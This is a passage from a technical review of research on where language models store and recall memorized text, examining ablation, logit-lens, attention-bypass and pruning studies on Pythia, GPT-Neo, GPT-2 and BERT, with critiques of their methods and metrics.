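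These numbers are fractions, as the appendix shows, although the main text refers to the "top-K%" of weights. They correspond to 0.02% and 0.002%. Pythia-1B has about 806 million weights outside its embeddings, so the two sets contain roughly 160,000 and 16,000 weights.

The smaller ablations raised the loss on control text by less than 0.1, or about 10% in perplexity. This is good evidence that the selected weights matter more for recalling these sequences than for predicting ordinary text. But the experiment used the same 64 sequences to choose the weights and to test the result, so without a second set of memorized texts, it can't show whether the weights matter for recall in general or only for these examples.

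At step 2,000, the model had completed 1.4% of its training and had probably not yet seen most of the rare passages, so it couldn't have stored them. The scores from that step still identified the weights it later needed to recall them. These weights may therefore be part of a general recall mechanism, with the content of individual passages stored elsewhere.

### One head in the smaller models

Eichin and colleagues also zeroed attention heads one at a time in the three attention layers where memorized sequences' updates were most aligned with one another. In models of up to 1B parameters, zeroing a single head was enough to remove most recall. After they zeroed head 0 in layer 0, the model reproduced only six of 64 sequences, five frequent and one rare. Beforehand, it would have reproduced roughly 51 to 58, assuming this sample had the same 10 to 20% failure rate as the listed sequences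 did in the initial check.

This ablation did more damage than the ones above, raising loss on the controls by about 0.25, a 28% increase in perplexity. A head in Pythia-1B has about two million weights, 13 times as many as the larger of the two sets above. The ablated head is also in the first layer, so removing it affects every later layer. The result shows that recall depends on the head, but the head may supply something basic, such as information about neighbouring tokens, that exact recall needs more than ordinary prediction does. The head is not known to share the preference for rare tokens found in GPT-Neo's head 2.

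Eichin and colleagues think a shared mechanism for memorization forms in this head during the first 10,000 steps. They compare it to early copying in a multilingual model, which learned to repeat words from its prompt before learning to translate them (Körner, Matveev and colleagues, 2026, *Copy First, Translate Later*).

The search found no such head in models of 1.4B parameters or more. The number of heads can't be the whole reason, since the 410M and 1.4B models both have 24 layers of 16 heads. In the larger models, recall appears to be spread over many heads. When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro used their selective pruning to remove 396 of Pythia-2.8B's 1,024 heads, the number of sequences it recalled fell from 20,000 to 2,875. Removing 396 random heads left 4,326, though perplexity more than doubled. Removing a different selection of 249 heads left 6,995. If one head controlled recall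 at this size, these counts would depend much more on which heads were removed.

### MLPs, attention and embeddings

Memorized text had its highest self-alignment in the MLP layers, at about twice the level in controls, yet most of the weights that the researchers zeroed were in attention. These results are compatible because self-alignment adds up all the weights in a component, while the ablation picks individual weights with extreme values. For example, if 1,000 MLP weights each lower a text's loss by 0.001 and ten attention weights each lower it by 0.05, the MLP's total is 1.0 and attention's is 0.5, but the ten most influential weights are all in attention.

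Another possibility is that attention brings together the cues that identify a passage and the MLPs then supply its words. In that case, zeroing a few attention weights would cut the MLPs off from those cues but leave the stored words in place. An ablation limited to MLP weights would help test this, but Eichin and colleagues don't report one. Neither they nor Stoehr and colleagues compare ablating lower-layer weights with ablating the same number of upper-layer weights, so the ablations are only indirect evidence for the lower-layer view.

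Eichin and colleagues dismissed the large updates to the embeddings as a by-product of training, because zeroing the weights harmed control text as well as recall. The experiment doesn't quite establish that, since every text that contains a token uses the same embedding for it. Zeroing part of that embedding harms all of those texts, whether or not the embedding also helps the model recall a particular passage.

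The simulation may also partly explain the large updates. AdamW divides each weight's update by the size of its recent gradients, which the researchers estimated from 256 separate sequences. If a token is absent from those sequences, the estimate for its input embedding is zero, and dividing by it can produce a very large update. In real training, the recent gradients include the current one, which limits this effect.

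### Simulated steps and missing records

The researchers had to estimate these histories because the deduplicated Pythia checkpoints they used, which were trained on data with duplicate documents removed, don't include the optimizer's records. They expect the estimate to shift updates by about 4% under simple assumptions and by less than 10% under harsher ones. These figures describe typical weights, not the special case of absent tokens. The researchers also left out momentum, the running average of gradients that AdamW uses for each step. With Pythia's settings, the current gradient gets only a tenth of the weight in that average, so a real step depends mostly on text from earlier batches.

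The simulation also covers only 33 of 143,000 steps, and it inserts each text at every checkpoint regardless of when the model encountered it. The results therefore show where Pythia would learn a passage if it appeared at that checkpoint, which may differ from where it did learn it. Some sequences from the published list of memorized text also failed when the researchers re-ran them. The list may be especially unreliable for the 160M model, which Prashanth and colleagues excluded from their own study because its memorized set behaved like an outlier, possibly due to a bug.

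Researchers could remove at least one of these limits by repeating the analysis on the version of Pythia-1B trained on the original Pile. EleutherAI has published 154 checkpoints with full optimizer records for that version, so the analysis could use the real histories and momentum.

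## Memorized idioms: early layers rank the word first, upper layers make it probable

Gradient studies show which weights a memorized passage depends on, but not how the prediction develops from layer to layer. In earlier work, posted in 2022 and published in May 2023, Haviv and colleagues used the logit lens to follow the last word of an idiom through GPT-2 and BERT.

### 814 idioms with one ending

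Haviv and colleagues wanted a set of phrases they could use with any model. The paragraph test can't provide one because each model reproduces different passages. They therefore used two criteria that depend only on the phrase. It must have one correct last word in any context, and that word must be predictable only from the whole prompt.

The first criterion is meant to exclude predictions based on general knowledge of the language, because these nearly always have alternatives. "To get there fast, you can take this" could continue with "road", "train" or "advice". The second criterion excludes phrases like "it's raining cats and dogs", where a model could guess "dogs" from "cats" without having seen the idiom.

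The researchers collected idioms from three published datasets and a language-teaching website, then filtered out 55.7% of them. Most of those removed, 48.5% of the collection, had fewer than four words. Such short idioms can have several plausible endings: "break a" could just as well lead to "window" or "promise" as to "leg". The researchers removed another 6.1% because at least three of four language models could predict the last word from a fragment of the prompt, and the final 1.6% because the last word was too similar in meaning to an earlier one. The filters removed phrases such as "boys will be boys" and "take it or leave it", and left 814 idioms with an average length of 4.7 words.

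The filters only approximate the criteria. The fragment test checks the second criterion fairly directly, but the minimum length is the only proxy for the first. For example, "Think outside the" stayed in the dataset, although "norm" would be a sensible ending. The dataset also isn't fully independent of the models studied, because one of them, GPT-2 medium, was among the four filtering models. This probably matters little, because that filter removed so few idioms.

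### What the idioms were compared with

An idiom counted as memorized if the model correctly predicted the first token of its last word. BERT fills in blanks instead of continuing a text, so the researchers gave it the prompt followed by a blank and a full stop.

| Model | Layers | Memorized idioms | Missed idioms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 364 (44.7%) | 450 |
| GPT-2 large | 36 | 392 (48.2%) | 422 |
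| BERT base | 12 | 230 (28.3%) | 584 |
| BERT large | 24 | 305 (37.5%) | 509 |

A third set consisted of Wikipedia snippets of similar length, which the researchers assumed were mostly not memorized. In every set, they tracked the word that the model finally predicted, which for a missed idiom is the model's wrong answer rather than the idiom's real ending. The tracked word therefore always ranks first in the final layer, and only its path through the layers can differ between sets.

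The missed idioms are also an imperfect control. Haviv and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have memorized some of them and still predicted another word.

### Candidate promotion and confidence boosting

In GPT-2 large, the average memorized word moved up the ranking until layer 20 of 36, while its probability stayed below 0.1. Haviv and colleagues call this phase candidate promotion. The probability then rose sharply in the remaining layers, a phase they call confidence boosting. In all four models, the final probability was above 0.6 for memorized idioms, compared with about 0.2 for missed idioms and Wikipedia snippets, which showed the two phases much less distinctly.

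They concluded that the models store and retrieve idioms in their early layers. On this account, the upper layers raise the probability of a word that already ranks first. However, "early" here covers just over half the model, because candidate promotion continues up to layer 20 of 36.

Memorized words also started further down the ranking. In GPT-2 medium, they started at around 6,000th on average out of about 50,000 tokens, compared with 3,000th for the other predictions. In GPT-2 large, the averages were around 3,000th and 1,500th. Word frequency doesn't seem to explain the difference, since its correlation with starting rank was weak in all four models. Haviv and colleagues suggest that local patterns, such as common word pairs, help ordinary predictions early on, whereas completing an idiom requires the whole phrase.

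Individual idioms vary a lot around these averages. When the researchers sorted GPT-2 medium's memorized idioms into seven groups, one group with 55% of the idioms started near the top of the ranking, so the long climb in the average must come mostly from the others. For example, if 55 words started at 100th place and 45 at 13,200th, the average would be close to 6,000th, even though most of the words started much higher. By contrast, the late rise in probability appeared in every group, and each group's final probability was above 0.5.

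The researchers also trained simple classifiers to tell memorized idioms from missed ones, using the path of the predicted word. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The actual results, in percent, were:

| Information given to the classifier | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 large | BERT base | BERT large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rank at every layer | 63.2 | 59.5 | 73.3 | 64.5 |
| Probability at the last layer | 79.5 | 83.3 | 77.7 | 74.2 |
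| Probability at every layer | 84.6 | 84.0 | 84.2 | 77.6 |

Ranks predicted memorization poorly, even though candidate promotion should be visible in them. In GPT-2 large, a classifier using ranks did no better than one given only the token identities, which reached 59.4%. Most of the information that separates memorized from missed idioms is already in the model's output. The gain from adding earlier layers' probabilities to the model's final confidence ranged from 6.5 points in BERT base to 0.7 in GPT-2 large, which is within the margin of error.

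### A steady rise can look like a sudden jump

The two phases may also owe some of their sharpness to the way softmax turns logits into probabilities. Suppose a word competes with 1,000 others whose logits are all 0. If the word's logit is z, its probability is

p = exp(z) / (exp(z) + 1,000)

and it ranks first as soon as z is above zero. As z increases, the probability changes like this:

| Logit of the word | Rank | Probability |
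| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | First | 0.007 |
| 5 | First | 0.13 |
| 7 | First | 0.52 |
| 9 | First | 0.89 |

If each layer added the same amount to the logit, a plot of the probability would stay almost flat for several layers and then rise steeply. The slope of the probability with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), which is about 0.007 at the top of the table and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is 0.5. A reader could easily mistake the bend for the start of a new process in the upper layers.

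The order of the phases is partly a result of arithmetic too. A word with a probability above 0.5 must rank first, since all the other words together have less than 0.5. So any word that ends up above 0.5 must rank first by the layer where it passes that threshold.

The comparison sets don't remove this problem, because their predictions end at much lower probabilities. In the example, a probability of 0.2 corresponds to a logit of 5.5 and 0.6 to a logit of 7.3. This difference of less than two units is enough to move one word through the steep part of the curve and leave the other below it. The models do end up far more confident about idioms they complete correctly, but these idioms have one right answer, which the model predicted, while the other sets contain wrong answers and sentences that could continue in many ways.

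Like the paragraph studies, this comparison lacks unmemorized text that the model predicts just as confidently. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* reports a late rise in newer models for unmemorized text as well. Ranks avoid the softmax problem because converting logits to probabilities doesn't change their order. On a logarithmic scale, the sets' ranks differed less at the start than in the raw numbers, and more in the upper layers. This is consistent with memorized words reaching first place and staying there sooner, though the classifier results suggest that the difference is a weak guide for any single idiom.

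### Removing MLP contributions

Haviv and colleagues also tested the two phases by ablation, using 100 idioms that GPT-2 medium had memorized. They treated the output of each MLP layer as a sum of 4,096 contributions:

M(ℓ) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + m₄₀₉₆v₄₀₉₆

Each v is a fixed vector in the model's weights, and each m is a number that depends on the input. In up to three consecutive layers at a time, they removed either the ten largest contributions, measured by the size of m times the length of v, or all the others. They then checked whether the predicted word changed.

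The effect of removing the smaller contributions fell steeply over the first ten layers and slowly after that. In layers 2 to 4, removing them pushed the idiom's last word down about 60 places in the ranking. From layer 11 on, the word nearly always stayed in first place, but its probability dropped by up to 33%. So the upper MLP layers made the word more probable but weren't needed to select it. These removals are better evidence than the shape of the probability curve that early and upper layers play different roles, because they show how the output changes when parts of the model are missing.

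The effect was unusually large in the first layer, where removing the smaller contributions changed the prediction for all 100 idioms. Removing just the ten largest was also very destructive, and in both cases the correct word fell below 6,000th place on average. Haviv and colleagues took this as a sign that the first layer is especially critical for memorized predictions, but they report no such ablation on missed idioms or Wikipedia snippets. The effect therefore can't be attributed to memory, since the first layer may be necessary for predicting any text.

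Huang and colleagues (2025) later ran a control of this kind on Llama-3.2-1B in *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*. Disabling the first MLP layer had a large effect on both literal sentences and idioms. Disabling the second did significantly less damage to literal sentences. Although the model and task were different, the result suggests that GPT-2's first-layer effect is largely general.

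The decline over the following layers has a similar weakness. Damage in layer 2 passes through 22 more layers, which may compound it, while damage in layer 23 passes through only one, so early ablations should do more harm for almost any prediction. The experiment also left attention intact and never removed more than three layers together, so it can't rule out that several upper layers have the same function and compensate for one another.

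### Facts

To test whether the pattern extends beyond idioms, Haviv and colleagues gave GPT-2 medium 17,855 factual statements with the last word missing, such as "The native language of Jean Marais is". The statements came from a dataset that leaves out easily guessed facts, and the researchers kept only those with one listed answer. The model completed 786 correctly. In these, the correct word again ranked near the top before its probability increased rapidly, from about layer 16 of 24. Rank and probability changed more gradually for the missed facts and the Wikipedia snippets.

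The probability then fell from 0.62 to 0.21 in the last two layers, which had not happened with idioms. Haviv and colleagues attribute this to facts having several acceptable endings. They checked 100 statements by hand, and 82 had more than one correct continuation among the model's top five predictions. This would explain a low final probability, but not why the probability was so high two layers earlier.

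The drop helps with the softmax problem. The facts finished with about the same probability as ordinary text, so their final confidence can't explain the earlier peak. However, they don't meet the criteria for idioms, and the model may have inferred some of the 786 facts from clues, for example by guessing a birthplace from a Spanish name.

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) applied the logit lens to facts in 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral families. Its prompts contradicted what a model had learned, for instance by stating that London is the capital of Poland and then asking for Poland's capital. At each layer, the paper compared the log-probabilities of the memorized answer and the answer given in the prompt. In all model families, the two separated decisively only in the second half of the network.

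This late separation can't come from the softmax curve. The denominator of the softmax is the same for both answers, so it cancels:

log p(London) − log p(Warsaw) = z(London) − z(Warsaw)

The result is still consistent with early promotion. Lower layers could promote both "Warsaw" and "London", with the two remaining close until later layers separate them. But the result does show that the ranking of the leading candidates can remain unsettled halfway through the model, at least when the prompt supports a wrong answer.

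### Idioms in larger and newer models

Larger models complete many idioms too. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization or Reasoning?*, used a similar last-word test in six languages. In English, completion rates ranged from 67% for GPT-4o to 80% for Aya-Expanse-32B. These figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-2's or with each other. Aya-Expanse passed if the right word was among its top five candidates, while GPT-4o had to produce it in at least one of five attempts. Kim and colleagues also found that models understood idioms better when they had memorized them, but the study did not look at layers.

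The studies that look at layers mostly concern the meaning of a complete idiom. Oh and colleagues used sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so", where "old" or "sick" would fit the figurative meaning and "angry" or "mad" the literal one. For each of 245 idioms, they added up the probabilities of 20 words that fit the figurative meaning and 20 that fit the literal one. They then replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at the idiom's tokens with an average over all the idiom sentences.

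In Llama-3.2-1B, making these replacements in layers 0 to 3 made the figurative continuations less likely and the literal ones more likely. For attention, the largest change was in layer 1, where the figurative probability fell by 0.30 and the literal one rose by 0.16. After layer 4, the replacements had almost no effect. The early layers were also crucial in Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models, which Oh and colleagues consider consistent with the GPT-2 results.

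Later layers still affect how the model interprets the idiom, but at other positions in the sentence. Once the vectors at the following words carry the idiom's meaning, changing the idiom's own tokens makes little difference. Oh and colleagues found that changing the vector at "because" instead shifted the interpretation most in the middle layers, roughly 4 to 10. When an earlier sentence supported a literal reading, attention in layers 3 to 7 helped move the model away from the figurative one.

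Gomes (2025), in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, also found that Gemma 2-2B processes idioms in early layers. He compared the model's internal vector for "That was a piece of cake" with its vector for "That was easy". By layer 4 their similarity was about 0.6, while the similarity for altered phrases such as "a slice of cake" stayed below about 0.45. He then replaced connections between tokens with ones from the altered phrases to find which connections the figurative meaning depended on. For the eight idioms he studied, attention mostly combined the words in layers 0 to 2, and the meaning formed in layers 3 to 5. One head in layer 2 mattered for six of the eight.

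Gomes's search stopped at layer 4 or 5, depending on the idiom, so it couldn't have found components in later layers. He stopped there because the similarity to the figurative meaning, relative to the altered phrases, had levelled off. He also notes that he tested only English idioms in one model.

Neither study tests recall of the last word. To complete "kick the bucket", a model has to predict "bucket" at the position of "the". Gomes found almost all the idiom-specific processing at the final word, when that word was already in the input. He measured only how well the model represented the meaning of the finished phrase, so his method would have missed a mechanism for predicting the last word. Early layers matter for an idiom's meaning, which makes early recall more plausible, but a model could process the meaning in those layers and still predict the last word in later ones.

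Dankers (2025) reports in *Memorisation meets compositionality in natural language processing* that translation models also treat idioms as units. When these models paraphrased an idiom instead of translating it word for word, its words attended more to one another and less to the surrounding text. The pattern held for seven target languages. But Dankers concludes from the thesis as a whole that memorization is spread over a range of layers.

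Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*, tried to steer models toward memorization or reasoning. They took the average difference between a model's internal vectors for memorization questions and reasoning questions, and added or subtracted a small multiple of it at one layer. The best layer in Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-3 4B varied with the language and the task. This is weak evidence against a single layer for idiom knowledge, because the average gains were only 0.14 to 1.26 percentage points and the researchers picked the best of about 15 layers each time, so the choice of layer could be mostly chance.

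In *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?*, Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on each layer's vectors to separate 20 idiomatic sentences from 20 ordinary ones. In Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy peaked at 97.5% in layers 12 to 16, the end of the model. In Gemma-3-1B, accuracy was highest at the input (85%) and fell to around chance by the final layer.

A classifier can tell the two groups of sentences apart at a layer even if the model doesn't retrieve idioms there, so the Llama result may not conflict with the early effects that Oh and colleagues found in the same model. In Gemma, for example, the classifier could separate the groups at the input, where the model has not yet combined the words. It must have relied on differences in vocabulary between sentences like "the dog is outside" and "bite the bullet".

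## The case for attention in the upper layers

The main evidence for the upper layers comes from disabling attention in one layer at a time. In *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) found that doing this near the top of a model greatly reduced verbatim recall but hardly changed its scores on standard benchmarks. They concluded that attention in the layers closest to the output is mainly responsible for memorization, while the earlier layers are crucial for generalization and reasoning.

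### Bypassing a layer's attention

At "by" in "play it by", an attention head might mix the value vectors like this:

0.5 · v(play) + 0.3 · v(it) + 0.2 · v(by)

The weights for all positions form a matrix with one row per position. Menta and colleagues replaced this matrix with the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The head's output at "by" is then just v(by), and its output at every other position likewise depends only on that position. They left the layer's MLP and normalising steps in place, along with all the other layers. The model therefore still has some information about "play" and "it" at "by", because lower layers have already moved it there, and the layers above can bring more.

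A bypassed layer still adds a vector to the residual stream, unlike a layer whose heads have been zeroed. If a head normally takes little from its own position, its contribution to this vector may differ from anything it added during training. Some of the damage may then come from the added vector rather than from the loss of information.

### The last quarter of GPT-Neo 1.3B

Menta and colleagues tested GPT-Neo models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters and Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion. For each family they used 15,000 training passages that models of every size had memorized well, with more than 90% extractable. The GPT-Neo models received 150 tokens and had to produce the next 50, while the Pythia models received the usual 32 and had to produce the next 32.

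They measured recall by exact match, by token accuracy (the share of continuation tokens that are correct at the same position) and by completion entropy. The last of these adds up, over the continuation, how widely the model spreads its probability:

completion entropy = −Σ Σ p log p

The inner sum runs over the vocabulary and the outer sum over the positions. The total is near zero when the model assigns almost all the probability to one token at every position, as it tends to do with memorized text.

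Five benchmarks measured general ability. ARC contains school science questions, PIQA tests knowledge of everyday physical tasks, and HellaSwag tests whether the model can choose the most plausible continuation of a short description. LAMBADA tests whether the model can predict the last word of a passage, and Wikitext measures perplexity on Wikipedia articles.

Menta and colleagues bypassed attention in one layer at a time of GPT-Neo 1.3B, which has 24 layers, numbered from 1. Bypassing it in any one of layers 18 to 24 generally caused what they describe as a significant drop in memorization and a negligible drop in benchmark performance. The intact model's exact-match score was above 0.9, because they chose passages it could recite, and both that score and token accuracy fell. Perplexity on Wikitext stayed close to its original level, and some of the altered models beat the intact one on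 LAMBADA. With an upper layer's attention bypassed, the model still continued a news story about English-speaking unicorns coherently, whereas bypassing early layers made the text break down.

The four Pythia models showed the same pattern, but the loss of recall shrank as the models grew. Menta and colleagues suggest that disrupting recall in larger models might require bypassing several layers at once, which they did not try. A single layer is a smaller part of a larger model, since Pythia 1.4B has 24 layers and Pythia 12B has 36. The choice of passages may also contribute, because even the smaller models could reproduce them. The larger models had probably memorized them more firmly, so their recall could survive a larger drop in confidence.

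### Two bounds on the disturbance

The paper also includes two mathematical bounds on how much a bypass can change the output of layer L+1, one for a bypass in that layer and one for a bypass in layer L.

A simplified derivation, with a single head and no MLP or normalization, shows how they differ. Let X(L) be the vectors that leave layer L, A(L+1) the attention matrix of the next layer, and W(L+1) the product of its value and output matrices. The head normally adds A·X·W to the stream. After the bypass it adds I·X·W, where I is the identity matrix. The difference is (A − I)·X·W, so

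change from a bypass in L+1 ≤ ‖A(L+1) − I‖ · ‖X(L)‖ · ‖W(L+1)‖

A bypass in layer L produces a difference of the same form one layer earlier, which then passes through layer L+1:

change from a bypass in L ≤ K · ‖A(L) − I‖ · ‖X(L−1)‖ · ‖W(L)‖

Here K is the largest factor by which layer L+1 can magnify a change in its input. Each later layer can multiply the change again by a factor of its own. If every factor were 1.1, a change at layer 2 of a 24-layer model could grow about eightfold by the last layer, and a change at layer 20 about 1.5-fold.

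Upper bounds like these limit how large a change can be, but they don't show that it will be large. They help explain why early bypasses can wreck a model. They don't show that interventions in deeper layers prevent memorized output without harming general ability, although Menta and colleagues present the theory as showing this. The bounds don't distinguish memorized text from any other text. If anything, a smaller disturbance should do less damage to recall, so the loss of recall from interventions in the upper layers is an experimental finding that the bounds don't predict.

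### Benchmarks that require no writing

A high benchmark score may not mean that the rest of the model still works. Bypassing attention in the first layer sometimes gave a high score, which Menta and colleagues call spurious because the model could no longer write anything coherent.

In the recall test, a model writes 32 or 50 tokens, each of which becomes input for the next. The benchmarks require much less writing. ARC, HellaSwag and PIQA supply the possible answers, LAMBADA requires only one word, and Wikitext provides the true text at every step. An intervention that makes a model worse at writing long, exact passages could therefore reduce recall without showing up in the benchmark results.

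Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, found this kind of discrepancy when they removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, only the earliest layers mattered much when they scored the models by the probability of each answer. When the models had to generate their answers, removing middle and deeper layers also caused substantial losses. On HellaSwag, removing an early layer from the Llama model lowered accuracy by up to 30 points, while removing later ones made almost no difference. Song and colleagues removed whole layers, so their results don't separate attention from MLPs, but they suggest that Menta and colleagues' benchmarks would have missed some upper-layer damage.

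Accuracy on these tests also has a limited range. In the GPT-Neo 1.3B results, all versions of the model score between about 0.25 and 0.40 on HellaSwag, where guessing among four endings gives 0.25. Even a drop to the guessing rate would lower accuracy by less than 15 percentage points.

Menta and colleagues go further and suggest that many layers contribute almost exclusively to memorization, because bypassing them barely affected PIQA and ARC-Easy, which they class as reasoning tasks. The relative losses were larger on HellaSwag and LAMBADA, their language tasks. Part of this contrast comes from the scoring, because PIQA has two answers per question. A model that falls from 0.70 to the chance score of 0.50 loses only 29% of its PIQA score, while on LAMBADA it could lose its whole score.

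### Fifty correct tokens in a row

Exact match is much less forgiving than the benchmarks. Let p be the chance that the model chooses the right token when all the earlier ones are right. If p is the same at every position and errors are independent, the chance of reproducing n tokens exactly is

exact match ≈ pⁿ

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this formula to explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. In their analysis of GPT-3's arithmetic, the jumps largely disappeared when they counted wrong digits instead of requiring the whole answer to be right. The same arithmetic can make a small loss of accuracy look like a loss of memory:

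| Accuracy per token (p) | Exact match, 32 tokens | Exact match, 50 tokens | Token accuracy over 50 tokens if the model never recovers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

A model that still chooses the right token 95% of the time would recite only 8% of the 50-token passages without error. Reciting 32 tokens is easier than reciting 50, so the GPT-Neo and Pythia results aren't directly comparable.

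Errors are not really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. In memorized text they may cluster in a few passages. If a bypass left 95% of the passages perfect and made every token wrong in the other 5%, the average accuracy would again be 0.95, but exact match would also be 0.95.

Token accuracy helps to distinguish an isolated error from a failure to recall the passage. If the model makes one mistake near the end, or returns to the text straight after a mistake, most tokens still match. The drop in token accuracy after upper-layer bypasses therefore shows that the model was getting more than an occasional word wrong. However, token accuracy can exaggerate the damage, because the model continues from its own mistakes. In the last column of the table, each passage is correct up to the first error and wrong from then on. A per-token accuracy of 0.95 then gives a token accuracy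 of 0.35. An extra word can have the same effect by shifting all the later tokens out of place.

Completion entropy avoids this problem because Menta and colleagues calculate it with the true passage as input. They report that all their recall measures worsened substantially when they bypassed later layers, so the model's predictions became less certain even when its own earlier errors couldn't affect them. But entropy doesn't show whether the correct token still ranked first. Counting how often it did, again with the true passage as input, would come closer to measuring how much of the passage the model retained.

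Memorized text also seems likely to survive a small, general disturbance. When Stoehr and colleagues changed random weights in GPT-Neo 125M, memorized continuations stayed almost intact, while the controls changed more. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro measured the gap between the two highest logits, which averaged 8.79 for memorized text in Pythia-2.8B and 2.01 for other text. In GPT-2 XL the figures were 7.68 and 2.02. A gap of 8 makes the leading token about 3,000 times as probable as the runner-up.

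A slight loss of precision should rarely overturn predictions that strong, which favours Menta and colleagues' view that upper-layer bypasses remove something recall needs. The evidence isn't conclusive, because these figures are averages and a single weakly predicted token can break recall of a passage. When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro removed attention heads that ordinary text didn't need, the gap for memorized text roughly halved, while the gap for other text barely changed. Those heads were not limited to the upper layers, so the result is better evidence that attention has a special role in recall than that this role belongs to the upper layers.

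### Other tasks that use upper attention

Other researchers have confirmed that models can do a lot without much of their upper attention. In *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It*, Tyukin, Dovonon and colleagues (2024) removed a third of the attention layers from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and its average benchmark performance fell by only 1.8%. They found that the deeper attention layers were the ones they could remove with little loss in performance.

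Models can sometimes also recall facts without attention in the upper layers. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, asked three 32-layer models for the capitals of 194 countries and skipped attention in every layer from a chosen one upward. When they started at about layer 20 to 25, the models answered roughly as well as before. In a related test, they replaced the internal vectors for "Italy" with those for "France" in a question about Italy's capital. Replacing them in the lower or middle layers changed the answer to "Paris", but in the top third the answer remained "Rome". By that point, the models had apparently already extracted the necessary information from the country's name.

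A model can retrieve a country's capital from training without attention in the upper layers, but a capital is a very short answer. To recite a paragraph, the model must repeatedly find the right place in the text, which may require upper-layer attention throughout. Dentan and colleagues found evidence of upper-layer attention between neighbouring tokens in some recalled passages, which fits this idea.

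But arithmetic depended on upper attention even more. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz tested Llemma-7B, a model trained for mathematics, on adding and subtracting single-digit numbers. Wherever they began skipping attention, accuracy fell to chance. They suggest that the model has to keep attending to the numbers because every token is critical to the answer. In another version, they left attention on but stopped updating the vectors at earlier positions from halfway up the model, and accuracy barely fell. The upper layers apparently needed to read the earlier tokens but not to process them further.

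Verbatim recall also requires every token to be right. Attention in the upper layers might therefore support exact output in general, whether the model is reciting, calculating or copying. Menta and colleagues could test this by asking an altered model to copy an unfamiliar 50-token passage from its prompt. If the model could still copy but not recite, the case for a memory-specific role would be much stronger.

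### Disrupting recall and storing it

Bypassing attention in the early layers of GPT-Neo 1.3B also ended almost all recall, but benchmark accuracy fell to chance as well, so the experiment can't show whether these layers had a specific role in memory. The experiment identifies layers where bypassing attention disrupts recall selectively, but the passages aren't necessarily stored in those layers.

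For example, suppose an MLP in layer 5 uses the words "subscribe" and "politics" to retrieve information about a newsletter form, and adds it to the residual stream at "politics". A head in layer 20 later copies that information to the position where the model is generating text. Bypassing layer 20 would stop the recitation and leave most other predictions unchanged. Bypassing layer 5 might damage the model so badly that we couldn't distinguish a loss of memory from the general damage. The experiment would then point to layer 20, although the information is stored in layer 5.

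Training experiments show that a model can memorize text without changing its attention weights. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) continued training the 160-million-parameter Pythia model with its attention heads frozen. When a chosen sequence appeared once in every 10,000 examples, the model learned to reproduce an average of 40 of its tokens, about 80% as many as a model with all its weights trainable. When the sequence appeared once in every 50,000 examples, training only the MLPs or only the attention heads was not enough to memorize it.

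They concluded that memorization requires MLP layers, while a model can largely reuse the attention it has learned from ordinary language. MLPs hold about twice as many of this model's weights as attention does, which gives them more room to store a sequence. A passage learned while the attention heads are frozen must be stored elsewhere, though reciting it may still depend on those heads. Menta and colleagues bypassed only attention and left MLPs for future work, so their results can't show that upper-layer attention matters more for memorization than the MLPs at any depth.

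A gentler intervention can also reduce recall from the lower layers without destroying the model. Eichin and colleagues did this by zeroing a single head in Pythia's first layer, at a moderate cost to ordinary prediction. Gupta, Waghela and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning as a Defense*, made a more direct comparison between the two ends of a model. They set the smallest weights to zero in either the first or the last quarter of the layers, including both attention and MLP weights. The share removed ranged from 10 to 15% in the smallest Pythia model to 35 to 45% in the largest. They then measured recall on 5,000 sampled sequences, with these average results:

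| Pythia model | Recall: intact | Recall: first quarter pruned | Recall: last quarter pruned | Perplexity: intact | Perplexity: first quarter pruned | Perplexity: last quarter pruned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 160M | 0.65% | 0.12% | 0.10% | 24.41 | 30.21 | 28.99 |
| 410M | 1.0% | 0.36% | 0.30% | 14.78 | 20.41 | 19.93 |
| 2.8B | 1.5% | 0.69% | 0.50% | 9.32 | 11.01 | 9.99 |
| 6.9B | 1.8% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 8.23 | 9.35 | 9.00 |
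| 12B | 2.2% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 7.42 | 8.79 | 8.33 |

Pruning the last quarter harmed ordinary prediction less in every model, in line with Menta and colleagues' results. It also appears to have reduced recall slightly more, but the numbers are too unreliable to support that ranking. The largest relative difference, in the 2.8B model, seems to be an error, because the detailed results in the appendix average 0.48% for the first quarter and 0.50% for the last. The intact 410M model also recited about 1.5% of sequences in one set of tests and 0.5% in the other, a much larger difference than that between pruning its first quarter and pruning its last.

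Pruning either the lower or the upper quarter of the layers removed a large part of the model's recall and left perplexity within about 40% of its original value. Recall therefore depends on weights in both quarters. The clearest difference is that pruning the upper quarter harms ordinary prediction less.

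## The case that recall has no layers of its own

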